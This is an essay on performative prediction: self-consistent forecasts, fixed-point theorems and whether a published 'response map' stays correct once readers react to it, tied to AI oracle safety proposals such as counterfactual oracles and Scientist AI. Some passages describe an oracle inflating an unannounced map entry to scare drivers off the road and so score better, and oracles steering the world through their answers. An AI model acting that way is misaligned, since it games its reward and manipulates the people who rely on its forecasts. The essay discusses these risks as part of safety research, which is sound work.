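# When an AI predictor publishes its full response map: do readers react to the map, and can the map stay correct?

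## Public forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can change the event it describes. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors withdraw their money and the failure becomes more likely, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. A traffic warning can be self-defeating, because drivers take another road and the predicted jam may never form. Machine learning researchers call a forecast's influence on its own outcome *performativity*. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether this influence makes it impossible to predict social events correctly.

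The argument has more recently been applied to oracle AI, a proposal for keeping advanced systems safe. An oracle AI answers questions about the world and pursues no goals of its own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, observe that such a system can still influence what it predicts. If it predicts stock prices, for example, people may buy or sell in response and so shift the prices. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, adds that this influence is intended, because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

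A predictor whose forecasts can change the outcome could publish a *response map* instead of a single number. The map is a table that lists the outcome that would follow each forecast the predictor might announce. Readers can react to the table too, so publishing it can change the outcomes it lists, just as announcing a single forecast can. The single-forecast case is older and simpler, and the same mathematics governs both.

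### Private and public forecasts

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority would set off activity that made it false. A forecaster who foresees the public's reaction and corrects for it faces an infinite regress, because the public then reacts to the corrected forecast, which needs another correction. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private forecasts, which stay with the forecaster and do not affect events, from public forecasts, which reach people who may act on them. They assumed that correct private forecasts are possible and asked whether such forecasts could stay correct once published.

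Take a bridge that commuters cross every evening, and a service that announces each afternoon a forecast p, the probability that the bridge will jam. Write R(p) for the outcome that follows if the service announces p and publishes nothing else. The outcome here is the actual probability of a jam, and R is the *response function*. Suppose that

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

If drivers hear that there is no risk, they all come and the bridge jams with probability 0.9. If they hear that a jam is certain, most stay away and the probability drops to 0.1. These drivers are a *contrarian audience*, meaning their reaction moves the outcome away from whatever the service stated. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls such people "hermits" because each does the opposite of what they expect the others to do. Its example is drivers choosing between two routes.

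In Morgenstern's regress, the service keeps correcting its forecast to account for the drivers' reactions. When it announces 0.9, the probability of a jam falls to 0.18. When it corrects the forecast to 0.18, the drivers come back and the probability rises to 0.756. The next two corrections give about 0.30 and 0.66. Every forecast in the sequence is wrong. But the service would be right at the first attempt if it announced 0.5, because R(0.5) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A forecast p is *self-consistent* if R(p) = p, which means it is still correct after the service announces it. Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point* of R.

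Heitzig objects that asking the oracle for the private forecast, the probability of a jam if nobody reads the answer, doesn't avoid these problems, because that assumption is false as soon as somebody reads it. If publishing no forecast affects drivers as a forecast of zero does, the private forecast for the bridge is 0.9. That figure is the probability of a jam on an evening when nobody reads the forecast, so it doesn't apply to an evening when all the commuters have read it.

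### The Grunberg–Modigliani–Simon theorem

Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing in the same year about election polls, proved that self-consistent forecasts like the one for the bridge exist under general conditions. If the outcome has a finite lower and upper bound, and R is continuous between them, at least one such forecast exists. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the outcome.

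Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the one-dimensional proof as a drawing exercise. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The outcome equals the forecast on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. A pencil that traces the graph without leaving the paper or the square must therefore touch the diagonal.

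Let g(p) = R(p) − p. Then g(0) = R(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = R(1) − 1 ≤ 0. If R is continuous, so is g, and g must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where the forecast is self-consistent. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the corresponding result for forecasts of many variables at once. Both results require bounds, which a probability always has. For an unbounded quantity, the response R(p) = p + 1 always exceeds the forecast by 1, so no forecast is self-consistent.

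The proof does not require the regress to converge, because the forecaster only has to solve the equation R(p) = p and announce the solution once. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem depended on convergence, with the forecaster reaching a correct forecast only after a long run of corrections. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that Buck had misunderstood it. The bridge example does not show the difference, because its corrections do converge, each landing on the other side of 0.5 from the last, at four-fifths of the distance. If the response is instead R(p) = 1 − p, corrections that start at 0.9 alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, although 0.5 is still self-consistent.

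Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one fixed point if the outcome always changes by less than the forecast does, meaning that the slope of R stays below some constant less than 1 in absolute value. The bridge meets this condition, with a slope of −0.8. Their example of a bank run fails it and has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

Palacio-Vera stresses that even when a self-consistent forecast exists, the forecaster must know R to find it, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Suppose announcements have only half the effect the service expects, so that the true response is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p. The self-consistent forecast is then about 0.64, and if the service announces 0.5, the bridge will jam on 70% of evenings.

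Even a predictor that knows R may have a reason to report a forecast that is not self-consistent. A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters so that an honest report earns the best expected score, as long as forecasts do not affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do affect outcomes, for every strictly proper rule there are response functions with a single self-consistent forecast where a different forecast scores better. The half-believed bridge is such a case. Under the quadratic rule, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast and what happens (1 for a jam, 0 for none), the expected penalty is 0.9 − 2.2p + 1.8p². It is smallest at p ≈ 0.61, where the true probability of a jam is about 0.66. Understating the risk brings out more drivers, which makes a jam more likely and therefore easier to predict.

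### Responses that jump

Drivers need not respond smoothly. Suppose that a navigation app diverts traffic whenever the forecast reaches 0.5 and does nothing otherwise:

R(p) = 0.8 for p below 0.5, and R(p) = 0.2 for p of 0.5 or more.

No forecast is now self-consistent. Any forecast below 0.5 leads to 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.2. The graph of R jumps from above the diagonal to below it at 0.5, without meeting it. The forecast with the smallest error is 0.5, which misses by 0.3. A service that keeps correcting its forecast to match the last result alternates between 0.2 and 0.8.

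Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a starker version, in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining the model on the latest data makes its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. They argue that such jumps in outcomes are common in practice because people often act on thresholds. Schools often assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and among public school students in Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff.

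Without some assumption about the shape of R, the guarantee mostly fails. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a modeller who assumes nothing beyond the causal graph (a diagram of which variables influence which) can count on a correct forecast only if the target does not depend on the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an economy that otherwise meets the usual assumptions, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

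### Votes, rounded figures and prices

The best-known objection to the theorem concerns Simon's own subject, elections. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) credits it to K. E. Aubert, who pointed out in 1982 that a vote share is not a continuous quantity. In Harel's example, a town has ten voters and two candidates. A candidate's share can take only eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, so it can never be 25%. R is therefore not defined on an unbroken interval, which the theorem requires. John D. Barrow made the same objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices.

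The objection is correct, and in some elections no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose six of the ten voters back the first candidate whenever the poll gives that candidate five votes or fewer, and five do so whenever it gives six or more. Then a forecast of five votes produces six, and a forecast of six produces five. But each of these forecasts is wrong by only one vote. If a large electorate's vote share responds continuously to the forecast, except for rounding to whole votes, a forecaster can announce the fixed point of the continuous response and miss by less than one vote. The objection does not apply to the first version of the bridge, where the forecast is a probability, because the chance of a jam can take any value between 0 and 1 even though the evening ends either with a jam or without one.

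Øfsti and Østerberg, also in 1982, raised a related difficulty. Newspapers print rounded figures, so a voter who reads 43% reacts the same way whether the forecaster computed 42.9% or 43.2%. R is therefore flat across each rounding interval and jumps at its edges. On the half-believed bridge, rounding to the nearest tenth leaves no self-consistent forecast. Drivers read anything from 0.55 up to 0.65 as 0.6, which produces an outcome of 0.66, and anything from 0.65 up to 0.75 as 0.7, which produces 0.62. The loss is again small, since a forecast just under 0.65 misses by little more than 0.01.

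Thresholds in behaviour do more harm. Harel cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's example of a retailer who charges $39.99 instead of $40 because many customers balk at the higher leading digit. If retailers are right, sales fall abruptly at $40. A jump like this, or like the app's rule at 0.5, does not shrink when the population grows or the forecaster prints more decimal places.

### Three kinds of self-defeating reaction

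Harel sorts the ways the theorem can fail by the kind of reaction that causes them, using three conditions: boundedness, continuity and *definability*, which requires that R have a specifiable value for every forecast. Continuity already implies definability, but Harel lists them separately because different reactions violate them.

A *weak* reaction is one that the forecaster can predict, from people who are not trying to make the forecast fail. Commuters react weakly when they avoid a jam because they want to get home. Such reactions can make the response discontinuous, and then a correct public forecast may not exist. Harel is right to say only "may", because a response that jumps can still equal the forecast at some other value. If the app's threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.5, with the same two outcomes, a forecast of 0.8 would come true.

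A *strong* reaction is unpredictable because it comes from creativity, though again nobody is trying to falsify the forecast. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the forecast and invents something that does. Since nobody could have specified this response beforehand, definability fails, and Harel concludes that a correct public forecast is then always impossible. That seems too strong, because a response that nobody can specify in advance may still have a fixed point. The forecaster would have no way to work it out but might hit it by luck. The asteroid forecast also fails for a reason that has little to do with surprise. If the physicist forecasts a collision, the engineer prevents it, and if the physicist forecasts a miss, nobody acts and the asteroid hits. Even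 a physicist who knew all about the engineer's talents would have no correct yes-or-no forecast to publish.

A *vicious* reaction comes from people who want to make the forecast false. If the forecaster can predict what they will do, the reaction breaks continuity, because they deliberately jump over the diagonal; if not, it breaks definability. Harel models it as a game in which the forecaster announces a value, then an agent who controls the variable chooses its actual value and wins by choosing anything else, so the forecaster always loses. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared this possibility to matching coins against an opponent who has already seen yours, but thought that it "does not seem to be empirically important". Harel replies with the case of wheat growers who hold back production to discredit the ministry economist who controls their price, and suggests that some shortages that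 follow price caps may arise this way. Harel admits that this is hard to check because firms would hide what they were doing.

The agent's control over the outcome matters more here than its hostility. In the game, the agent controls the variable completely. If saboteurs have only limited influence, and it varies smoothly with the forecast, the theorem applies to them as to anyone else. Even if the drivers whose response is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p were all acting out of spite towards the traffic service, a forecast of 0.5 would still come true.

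### Writing down the whole response

With the step-shaped response, the service has no correct number to announce. It is not short of knowledge, however. It knows what would follow from every announcement it could make, and the whole of that knowledge fits into two lines:

| Forecast announced | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.2 |

This is a response map. M(p) is the outcome that a map M lists for the forecast p, and here the service has set M(p) = R(p) for every p. It could not do this for a strong reaction, where R is unknown, but it could if R had a jump, because a table can list a jump as easily as a slope. Both lines are correct for an evening on which drivers hear only one forecast. If drivers who have seen the map keep responding to forecasts as they did before, a service that published both lines would describe the situation fully and correctly,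 even though every single forecast is false.

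## What a published response map claims

If seeing the two-line table changes how drivers respond to forecasts, whether the table is correct depends on which situation its lines describe. One line gives a jam probability of 0.8 for any forecast below 0.5. This could be the probability when the service announces such a forecast without publishing the table, or when drivers already have the table when they hear the forecast. It is unclear whether the line applies at all when the service publishes the table but announces no forecast.

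The *reaction to the map*, S(M, p), is the outcome that follows if the service publishes the map M and then announces p. The three situations compare as follows.

| What the service publishes | What it then announces | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| no map | p | R(p) |
| the map M | p | S(M, p) |
| the map M | nothing | not an entry in M |

### A map of single announcements

Suppose first that M(p) gives the probability of a jam on an evening when drivers hear the forecast p and see no map. The map is then correct if M(p) = R(p) for every p, and publishing it cannot make it false. In the smooth version of the bridge, where R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, the entry for a forecast of 0.2 is 0.74. Publishing the map doesn't change the fact that the bridge would jam with probability 0.74 if the service announced 0.2 and drivers had seen nothing else.

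But that entry describes what happens when drivers haven't seen the map, and any driver reading it has. To get tonight's risk from it, the driver must assume that publishing the map changed nobody's behavior. The entry is more useful to the service's staff while they are deciding what to announce. If they keep the map private and announce 0.2, they can expect a jam with probability 0.74.

### A map that allows for its own readers

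Drivers will probably take the entries to be about tonight. For that claim to be correct, the map must satisfy

M(p) = S(M, p) for every p.

A map that does so is *self-consistent*, meaning it stays correct after the service publishes it. The map M appears on both sides of the equation, just as the forecast p does in R(p) = p.

The map that lists R can easily fail this test. Suppose drivers look up the announced forecast in the map and treat the entry as the real forecast. The service publishes M(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p and announces 0.2. Drivers find the entry 0.74 and react to it, so the probability of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.74, or about 0.31. In general, S(M, p) = R(M(p)) = 0.18 + 0.64p, which agrees with the map only at p = 0.5. Every other entry would be correct on an evening without a map but is wrong tonight because drivers use the map.

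With the step-shaped response, the same habit reverses the whole table, making every entry wrong by 0.6. Suppose the navigation app applies its threshold to the table entry instead of the announced figure. If the service announces 0.3, the app reads the entry of 0.8 and diverts traffic, which lowers the risk to 0.2. If the service announces 0.7, the app reads the entry of 0.2 and does nothing, so the risk is 0.8.

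If drivers and the app ignore the map, then S(M, p) = R(p), and the original table is also correct about tonight. Whether another map would be correct for people who use it depends on how S changes with M.

### Publishing the map alone

Suppose the service publishes the map but announces no forecast. Each entry describes what follows an announcement, so what happens that evening can't confirm or refute any of them. The bridge may still jam, but no entry gives the probability of a jam without an announcement.

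An evening when drivers have the map also differs from an ordinary evening without a forecast. Heitzig allows an oracle to report a set of probabilities and treats the empty set as a refusal to answer, which gives a baseline for what happens when people have no information. For the bridge, that baseline is 0.9. But drivers who have the map do have information and may be able to work out a forecast from it.

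They can do so if the map has exactly one self-consistent forecast, as M(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p does. A driver inclined to expect 0.2 can see from the map that the risk would be 0.74 if everyone expected 0.2. The same check rules out every figure except 0.5. The bridge will jam with probability 0.5 if all the drivers make this calculation, expect the others to make it too, and react to a figure they work out as they would to one they hear. In that case, the service has indirectly announced a forecast of 0.5 by publishing the map.

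Harel makes the same point about scientific theories. If a scientist publishes the theory that all Sundays are rainy and people believe it, they can deduce for themselves that next Sunday will be rainy. Harel's wheat growers deduce from an economist's published theory that the price will fall, so they plant less, which drives the price up.

This inference is hard for drivers, however. Suppose only 30% of them make the calculation, the rest behave as they would without a forecast, and each group affects the risk in proportion to its size. The probability of a jam is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78.

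If the map has no self-consistent forecast, even perfect reasoners get no such guidance. Suppose the drivers themselves follow the threshold rule, with no app involved. The table shows that if they all expected a risk below 0.5, the risk would be 0.8, and if they all expected 0.8, it would be 0.2. No shared expectation would come true, so drivers must stop reasoning at some arbitrary point or fall back on habit. If half end up expecting 0.2 and half 0.8, and their effects again add in proportion, the risk is 0.5, which neither line of the table lists. When a map has several self-consistent forecasts, readers can narrow the possibilities to those forecasts (three in the bank run), but the map gives them no reason to choose one.

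The service could try to close the gap by adding the line "no forecast announced: x" to the table. Drivers know that the service has announced no forecast, so they can tell that this line applies tonight, and it works as an ordinary forecast of x. On the smooth bridge, x = 0.5 is correct if drivers react to the line as they would to an announcement. With the step-shaped response, no value of x is correct, for the same reason that no single forecast was. Publishing the map alone avoids the original problem only because the map omits the case that actually occurs, in which no forecast is announced.

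### Asking about a world where nobody reads the answer

Some AI safety researchers want oracles to answer questions about hypothetical situations, because an oracle that predicts the effects of its own answers might learn to use those effects. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if nobody will read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which is called an *erasure*. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone sees the answer. Since it can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, its best policy is to predict what happens in that case, and it gains nothing by manipulating readers.

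Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased, the company earned its baseline profit. If the public saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the predicted figure. With training, the network's error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network's target was 6, and publishing that figure raised the profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have been self-consistent, because it solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p, but the network was not trained to report it.

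The hypothetical also needs careful wording. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if an oracle's answer is erased, users must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's prediction might take this into account and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Similarly, a forecast for an evening when the bridge service publishes nothing is no use as a baseline if commuters would then turn to a rival service.

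Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* for Scientist AI, their proposal for a system that estimates probabilities without having goals. They worry that when several predictions would each come true if announced, even a system that only predicts can in effect choose among those outcomes. They suggest asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output has no influence, for instance because someone deletes the output immediately.

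### The wrong-world objection

Heitzig's objection to private forecasts also applies here, because the answer describes "the wrong world" once somebody has read it. The objection is correct but incomplete. In the company experiment, this mismatch reduced the oracle's profit by 1.8 units against a baseline of 6. Heitzig proposes that the oracle predict what will happen after someone reads the answer, and deal separately with the possibility that several answers are self-consistent.

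The best reply is that an oracle could answer many hypothetical questions besides "what if nobody reads this?" Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe another in *The Scientist AI*. During training, they would ask the system how probable an event would be "if you were to output q", for different values of q, even though the system might actually output something else. For the bridge, the answers are the values of R, one for each forecast. Most of them are about evenings that never happen, but one is about the actual evening. If the service announces only 0.5, that value is R(0.5), the risk when drivers have heard 0.5.

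Heitzig's own method needs the same information. It assumes that the oracle can estimate what would follow each report it might make, and it uses those estimates to find a set of probabilities to report. So Heitzig objects only to reporting the answer to a hypothetical question whose assumption is false, not to hypothetical questions in general.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build the reply into the design of Scientist AI. They treat each released prediction as an *intervention*, so the system estimates what would happen if something outside it set the released figure to q. There can be a definite answer for every q even when no forecast is self-consistent. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses what to release by searching for a q that matches the system's estimate of what will happen once q is public. If none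 exists, it can release one that comes close, such as 0.5 for the step-shaped bridge.

This answers Heitzig as long as the service releases one figure and keeps the others private. If it publishes them all as a map, the wrong-world objection applies to the whole map, because every entry describes an evening that will not happen, one on which drivers hear a single forecast and see no map. To meet the objection, the system would have to predict how likely a jam is if the service publishes this map, M, and then announces q. That probability is S(M, q), so the map is right about tonight only if its entry for each q already equals S(M, q).

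A more modest defence of counterfactual answers is that people sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we hope its predictions will lead us to prevent them. A self-consistent forecast could hide the danger. If a warning would prompt repairs that prevent a flood, a forecast that accounts for the repairs may show a low risk, and readers may not realise that the risk is low only if they act. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing two conditional forecasts, one assuming society does nothing and one assuming it responds.

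Zezulka and Genin argue more generally that counterfactual outcomes are the right thing to predict in typical decisions about who should receive a limited resource. For example, a school with places on a tutoring scheme needs to know how each pupil would do with and without tutoring. A city deciding whether it needs traffic forecasts would also want to know that the risk without them is 0.9. But that figure doesn't help a commuter who has already heard a forecast and is deciding whether to drive. Whether a counterfactual answer describes the relevant situation therefore depends on what the reader has to decide.

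### Maitzen's regress

The philosopher Stephen Maitzen raised a more basic doubt about whether we can even understand a prediction that takes its own announcement into account. A visitor to the website AskPhilosophers had imagined a demon that can predict any human action. The demon predicts which sandwich the visitor will have for lunch, seals the prediction in an envelope, and turns out to be right. But if the visitor learned the prediction before eating, they could presumably choose another sandwich. The demon could predict the effect of telling the visitor, but the visitor could then defy that prediction too.

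Maitzen (2012) replied that it is unclear what the demon has told the visitor. Suppose the demon says (a) that it has predicted what the visitor will eat. Once it has said so, it has really told the visitor something different, (b) that it has predicted what the visitor will eat given that it has told the visitor (a). But then the prediction must also allow for the visitor being told (b), which gives (c), and so on forever. Maitzen doubted that anyone could understand the story well enough to see what follows from it, but was unsure whether a similar argument in an earlier co-written article had convinced anyone else.

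The same regress can arise with a response map. A map of R leaves out the effect of its own publication. If the service corrects the map for the effect of publishing R, drivers will see the corrected map instead, and they may react differently to it.

Morgenstern's regress produced a series of wrong numbers, whereas Maitzen's produces statements with different contents. The reply to Morgenstern still helps, because a statement can take its own announcement into account. When the service announces 0.5 for the smooth bridge, it means that the bridge will jam with probability 0.5 given that drivers have heard this forecast. Drivers need to hear only the number, and the service can check it by solving R(p) = p. This answers an objection Maitzen might raise, that nobody understands the words "this forecast". The equation M(p) = S(M, p) lets a map refer to its own publication in the same way. Maitzen's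 argument shows that telling people a prediction can change what it has to be a prediction of, but not that every prediction must change when people hear it. Whether a hierarchy of maps about maps ever stops changing is a further question.

### Entries that nobody can check

Even if a service knew which kind of evening its map described, it could check very little of the map. Each evening it announces at most one forecast, and the outcome tests only the entry for that forecast. Heitzig notes that this makes it hard to estimate how people would react to reports the oracle does not make. Statisticians face the same problem when they study the effects of a treatment. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), citing the statistician Paul Holland, notes that we can observe only one of the possible outcomes for each case.

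One evening provides little evidence even about the entry it tests. An entry of 0.74 is a probability, but the evening produces only a jam or no jam. If the service announced each of eleven forecasts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on a hundred evenings, this would take about three years. The service could then estimate each probability to within roughly ten percentage points, provided that nothing else about the traffic changed. On many of those evenings, it would have to announce a figure it expected to be wrong.

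The results would also depend on whether drivers had the map. Evenings before publication test R, and evenings after publication test S(M, p) for the map in circulation. If the service corrects one entry, it has a new map, and drivers may react differently to all the other entries. Harel prefers comparisons over time for a related reason. Scientists cannot observe what would have happened if a theory had stayed private, but they can check whether its predictions came true before people believed it and failed afterwards.

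A service can try to calculate an untested entry instead. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* describes the standard method, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The service starts from what it observed, infers the hidden conditions, changes the action and works out what would have followed. If the bridge jammed after a forecast of 0.5, for example, the service might infer that a football match had brought extra traffic, then calculate what the same drivers would have done after hearing 0.2. The accuracy of the answer depends on the service's model of the drivers, and sometimes the evidence narrows the answer only to a range. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is still an open problem. As a partial remedy, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which predictions affect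 outcomes and including the results in the training data.

The meaning of an entry also depends on whether the oracle treats it as an ordinary conditional probability or as the effect of an intervention. The conditional probability of a jam given a forecast of 0.2 is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability that the service announces 0.2. If the service is certain to announce 0.5, this is zero divided by zero, and any number would fit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI could use this kind of freedom to influence the world through its answers. Treating the forecast as an intervention avoids the division by zero, because the oracle has to work out how drivers would react to 0.2, however unlikely the service is to announce it.

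But a definite answer can still be wrong, and if the service never announces that forecast, nobody will find out. Drivers can still see the untested entries and may react to them. Suppose some drivers stay at home whenever any entry in the map exceeds 0.95. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy on the announced forecast could inflate an entry for a forecast that will never be announced. Fewer people would then drive, a jam would become unlikely and therefore easier to predict, and the oracle would score better on the announced forecast.

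## Whether readers react to the map: reasons and evidence

An oracle can gain from inflating an unused entry only if drivers pay attention to the map. If they ignore it, S(M, p) equals R(p), so any difference between the two comes from drivers reacting to the map.

The size of the gap depends partly on how many people use the map. When the service announced 0.2 on the smooth bridge, every driver treated the map's entry of 0.74 as the real risk. Suppose only a share λ of drivers do this and the rest react to the announcement. If each group affects the risk in proportion to its size, the probability of a jam is about 0.74 − 0.43λ. The entry is then wrong by about two percentage points if 5% of drivers use the map, and by 13 points if 30% do. At 5%, the service would need more than four years of evenings with the same announcement to detect the error.

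### What readers can learn from a map

A response map shows a driver how other drivers will respond to a forecast, which a single forecast of 0.2 does not. People need this information in a problem described by the economist Brian Arthur. El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable on a Thursday night unless it is crowded, and people must decide whether to go without knowing who else will. Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, quotes Arthur's two reasons for thinking that they cannot deduce the attendance. They do not know how the others form their expectations, and any expectation they all share will be wrong, since everyone goes if everyone believes that few will. A response map would show them how the others respond, because it lists the attendance that follows from each shared expectation.

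Böhm replies that good forecasts often do exist, but people miss them because they look among the wrong kinds of forecasting rule. In one version of the problem, people also dislike an empty bar. In Böhm's example formula, a visit is worth 4n(1 − n) to each visitor when a share n of the population goes. If an evening at home is worth 0.75, going out is better only when n is between 0.25 and 0.75, which gives the following map.

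| Attendance everyone expects | Attendance that follows |
|---|---|
| below 25% | nobody |
| between 25% and 75% | everyone |
| above 75% | nobody |

The only self-consistent forecast here is zero, which would lead everyone to stay at home and get 0.75. Böhm observes that people could reach this outcome if they all adopted that forecast, or if an outside analyst pointed out that no other forecast was consistent.

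But readers of the map can see that they could do better. If half of them went, each visitor would get 1 and nobody at home would lose anything. A forecast of 50% cannot achieve this on its own, because everyone would come. But people who had read the map could agree to take turns, going on alternate Thursdays, and then a forecast of 50% would lead to a half-full bar. The agreement would benefit its members and make the middle line of the map false.

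Something similar could happen in the bank run, where forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Depositors who hear only 0.9 have good reason to withdraw. If they can also see that a forecast of 0.1 would have come true too, the largest depositors might publicly promise to leave their money in. The bank would then be less likely to fail than the map's entry for 0.9 indicates.

Readers can also deduce an unannounced forecast, as the drivers did when they worked out 0.5 from the smooth map. Harel adds that people must also believe the theory for publication to have this effect, and that they can start or stop believing it long after it appears. A map could go unread for years and start to change the traffic only after a newspaper vouched for it.

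Harel also requires that people react to what a prediction claims, and gives an example in which they do not. A scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because the scientist is well known, without forming any view about the figure, and their reports bring the total up to it. A map could influence people in a similar way. If news about it reminds them that the bridge often jams, some may stay at home without reading its entries. The service must allow for this, since S(M, p) includes everything that follows publication. But to find out whether people used the entries, an experimenter would have to compare the map with an equally well-publicised table with different entries.

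### A target for opponents

People who dislike a forecast can attack its credibility. According to *When Predictions Become News*, Democrats claimed that the New York betting market was "rigged" when Charles Evans Hughes led Woodrow Wilson there during the 1916 presidential election, and the press reported the claim. Such accusations can work even if they are false. The experiment in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* tested how willing managers were to base decisions on a market that others might have manipulated. Managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also reduced their trust and worsened their decisions, even when nobody had manipulated the market.

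A map gives opponents a choice of forecasts to falsify. Harel's wheat growers, who held back production to discredit an economist, had to falsify whatever figure the economist announced. Opponents of a map can study it in advance, pick the entry that would be easiest to falsify, and wait for the service to announce that forecast. One conspicuous failure might then discredit all the other entries.

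Whether a successful attack makes the map wrong depends on what people stop believing. If drivers dismiss the map but still trust the announced forecast, a map that lists R stays correct. If they also trust the forecast less, they respond to it more weakly, and the map becomes wrong. On the half-believed bridge, where R(p) = 0.9 − 0.4p, the probability of a jam after an announcement of 0.2 is 0.82, but the published entry is 0.74.

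### Readers who see only the output

There is a good case that most people would not look at the map, although everything so far assumes that they do. Machine learning researchers study a close relative of the response map called the *distribution map*, which gives, for each predictive model an institution might use, the data that would result once people had reacted. In the standard theory, the data can depend on the model's exact parameters, as if every loan applicant knew every coefficient in the bank's formula. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, call this unrealistic for most situations, because institutions usually keep their models private and people see only the predictions. They quote Izzo and colleagues, who thought people were unlikely to react to particular parameters "unless the population being modelled consists mostly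 of data scientists". People are more likely to respond to a few coarse facts about how the model behaves.

One theoretical approach assumes that two models produce the same reaction if they give the same output for every input, even if their parameters differ. Another assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction about that person. In a school that gives extra help to pupils at risk of not graduating, this would mean that other pupils' scores do not affect a pupil's chance of graduating. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a real school has limited resources, so help for one pupil may mean less for another. Parents would then have reason to care about other pupils' scores and how the school responds to them.

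The objection is strong when the map is large. A forecast of ten variables, each with eleven possible values, needs a map with about 26 billion entries, which nobody will read. But the map for the step-shaped bridge has only two lines. A newspaper could print it whole, or reduce it to the advice that forecasts below 50% mean a jam. Commuters who acted on that advice would be reacting to a coarse summary, as Izzo and colleagues expect, and their reaction would be enough to make the map wrong.

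One determined reader can work out a predictor's map and exploit it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a report about a fraudster who worked out a digital lender's unpublished algorithm by studying its approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. The fraudster then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

How soon people react also varies. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours after navigation systems change the routes they recommend, whereas loan applicants may need years to learn how best to respond to a new model. A service that tested its map in the first week might therefore find no reaction and wrongly conclude there would never be one.

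### Theories that survive being believed

Morgenstern's regress of 1928 concerned forecasts, and he later raised the same problem for theories. In the 1970s he and Schwödiauer introduced *theory absorption*, which Güth and Kliemt developed further in 2004. As Morone, Sandri and Uske (2006) explain in *On the absorbability of the Guessing Game Theory*, a theory about people is *absorbable* if it is still true after they have learned it, accepted it and taken it into account. A response map is a theory about its readers, and the condition M(p) = S(M, p) for every p requires the map to be absorbable.

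Equilibrium theories in economics meet this requirement under their own assumptions. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. If everyone accepts the prediction and expects others to do the same, nobody has a reason to act differently from it. But Morone and colleagues note that economists had hardly discussed whether people with limited powers of reasoning can absorb such a theory.

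*Self-Referentiality of Economic Theories and Theory Absorption* (2009) distinguishes noticing that a theory applies to one's own situation from complying with it. A driver may read the map without realising that it describes tonight's traffic, including their own choice. A player who accepts an equilibrium theory has a reason to comply with it, but a driver who accepts that an announcement of 0.2 leads to a jam has a reason to stay at home, which makes the jam less likely. In a contrarian audience like this, drivers make the map wrong because they believe it.

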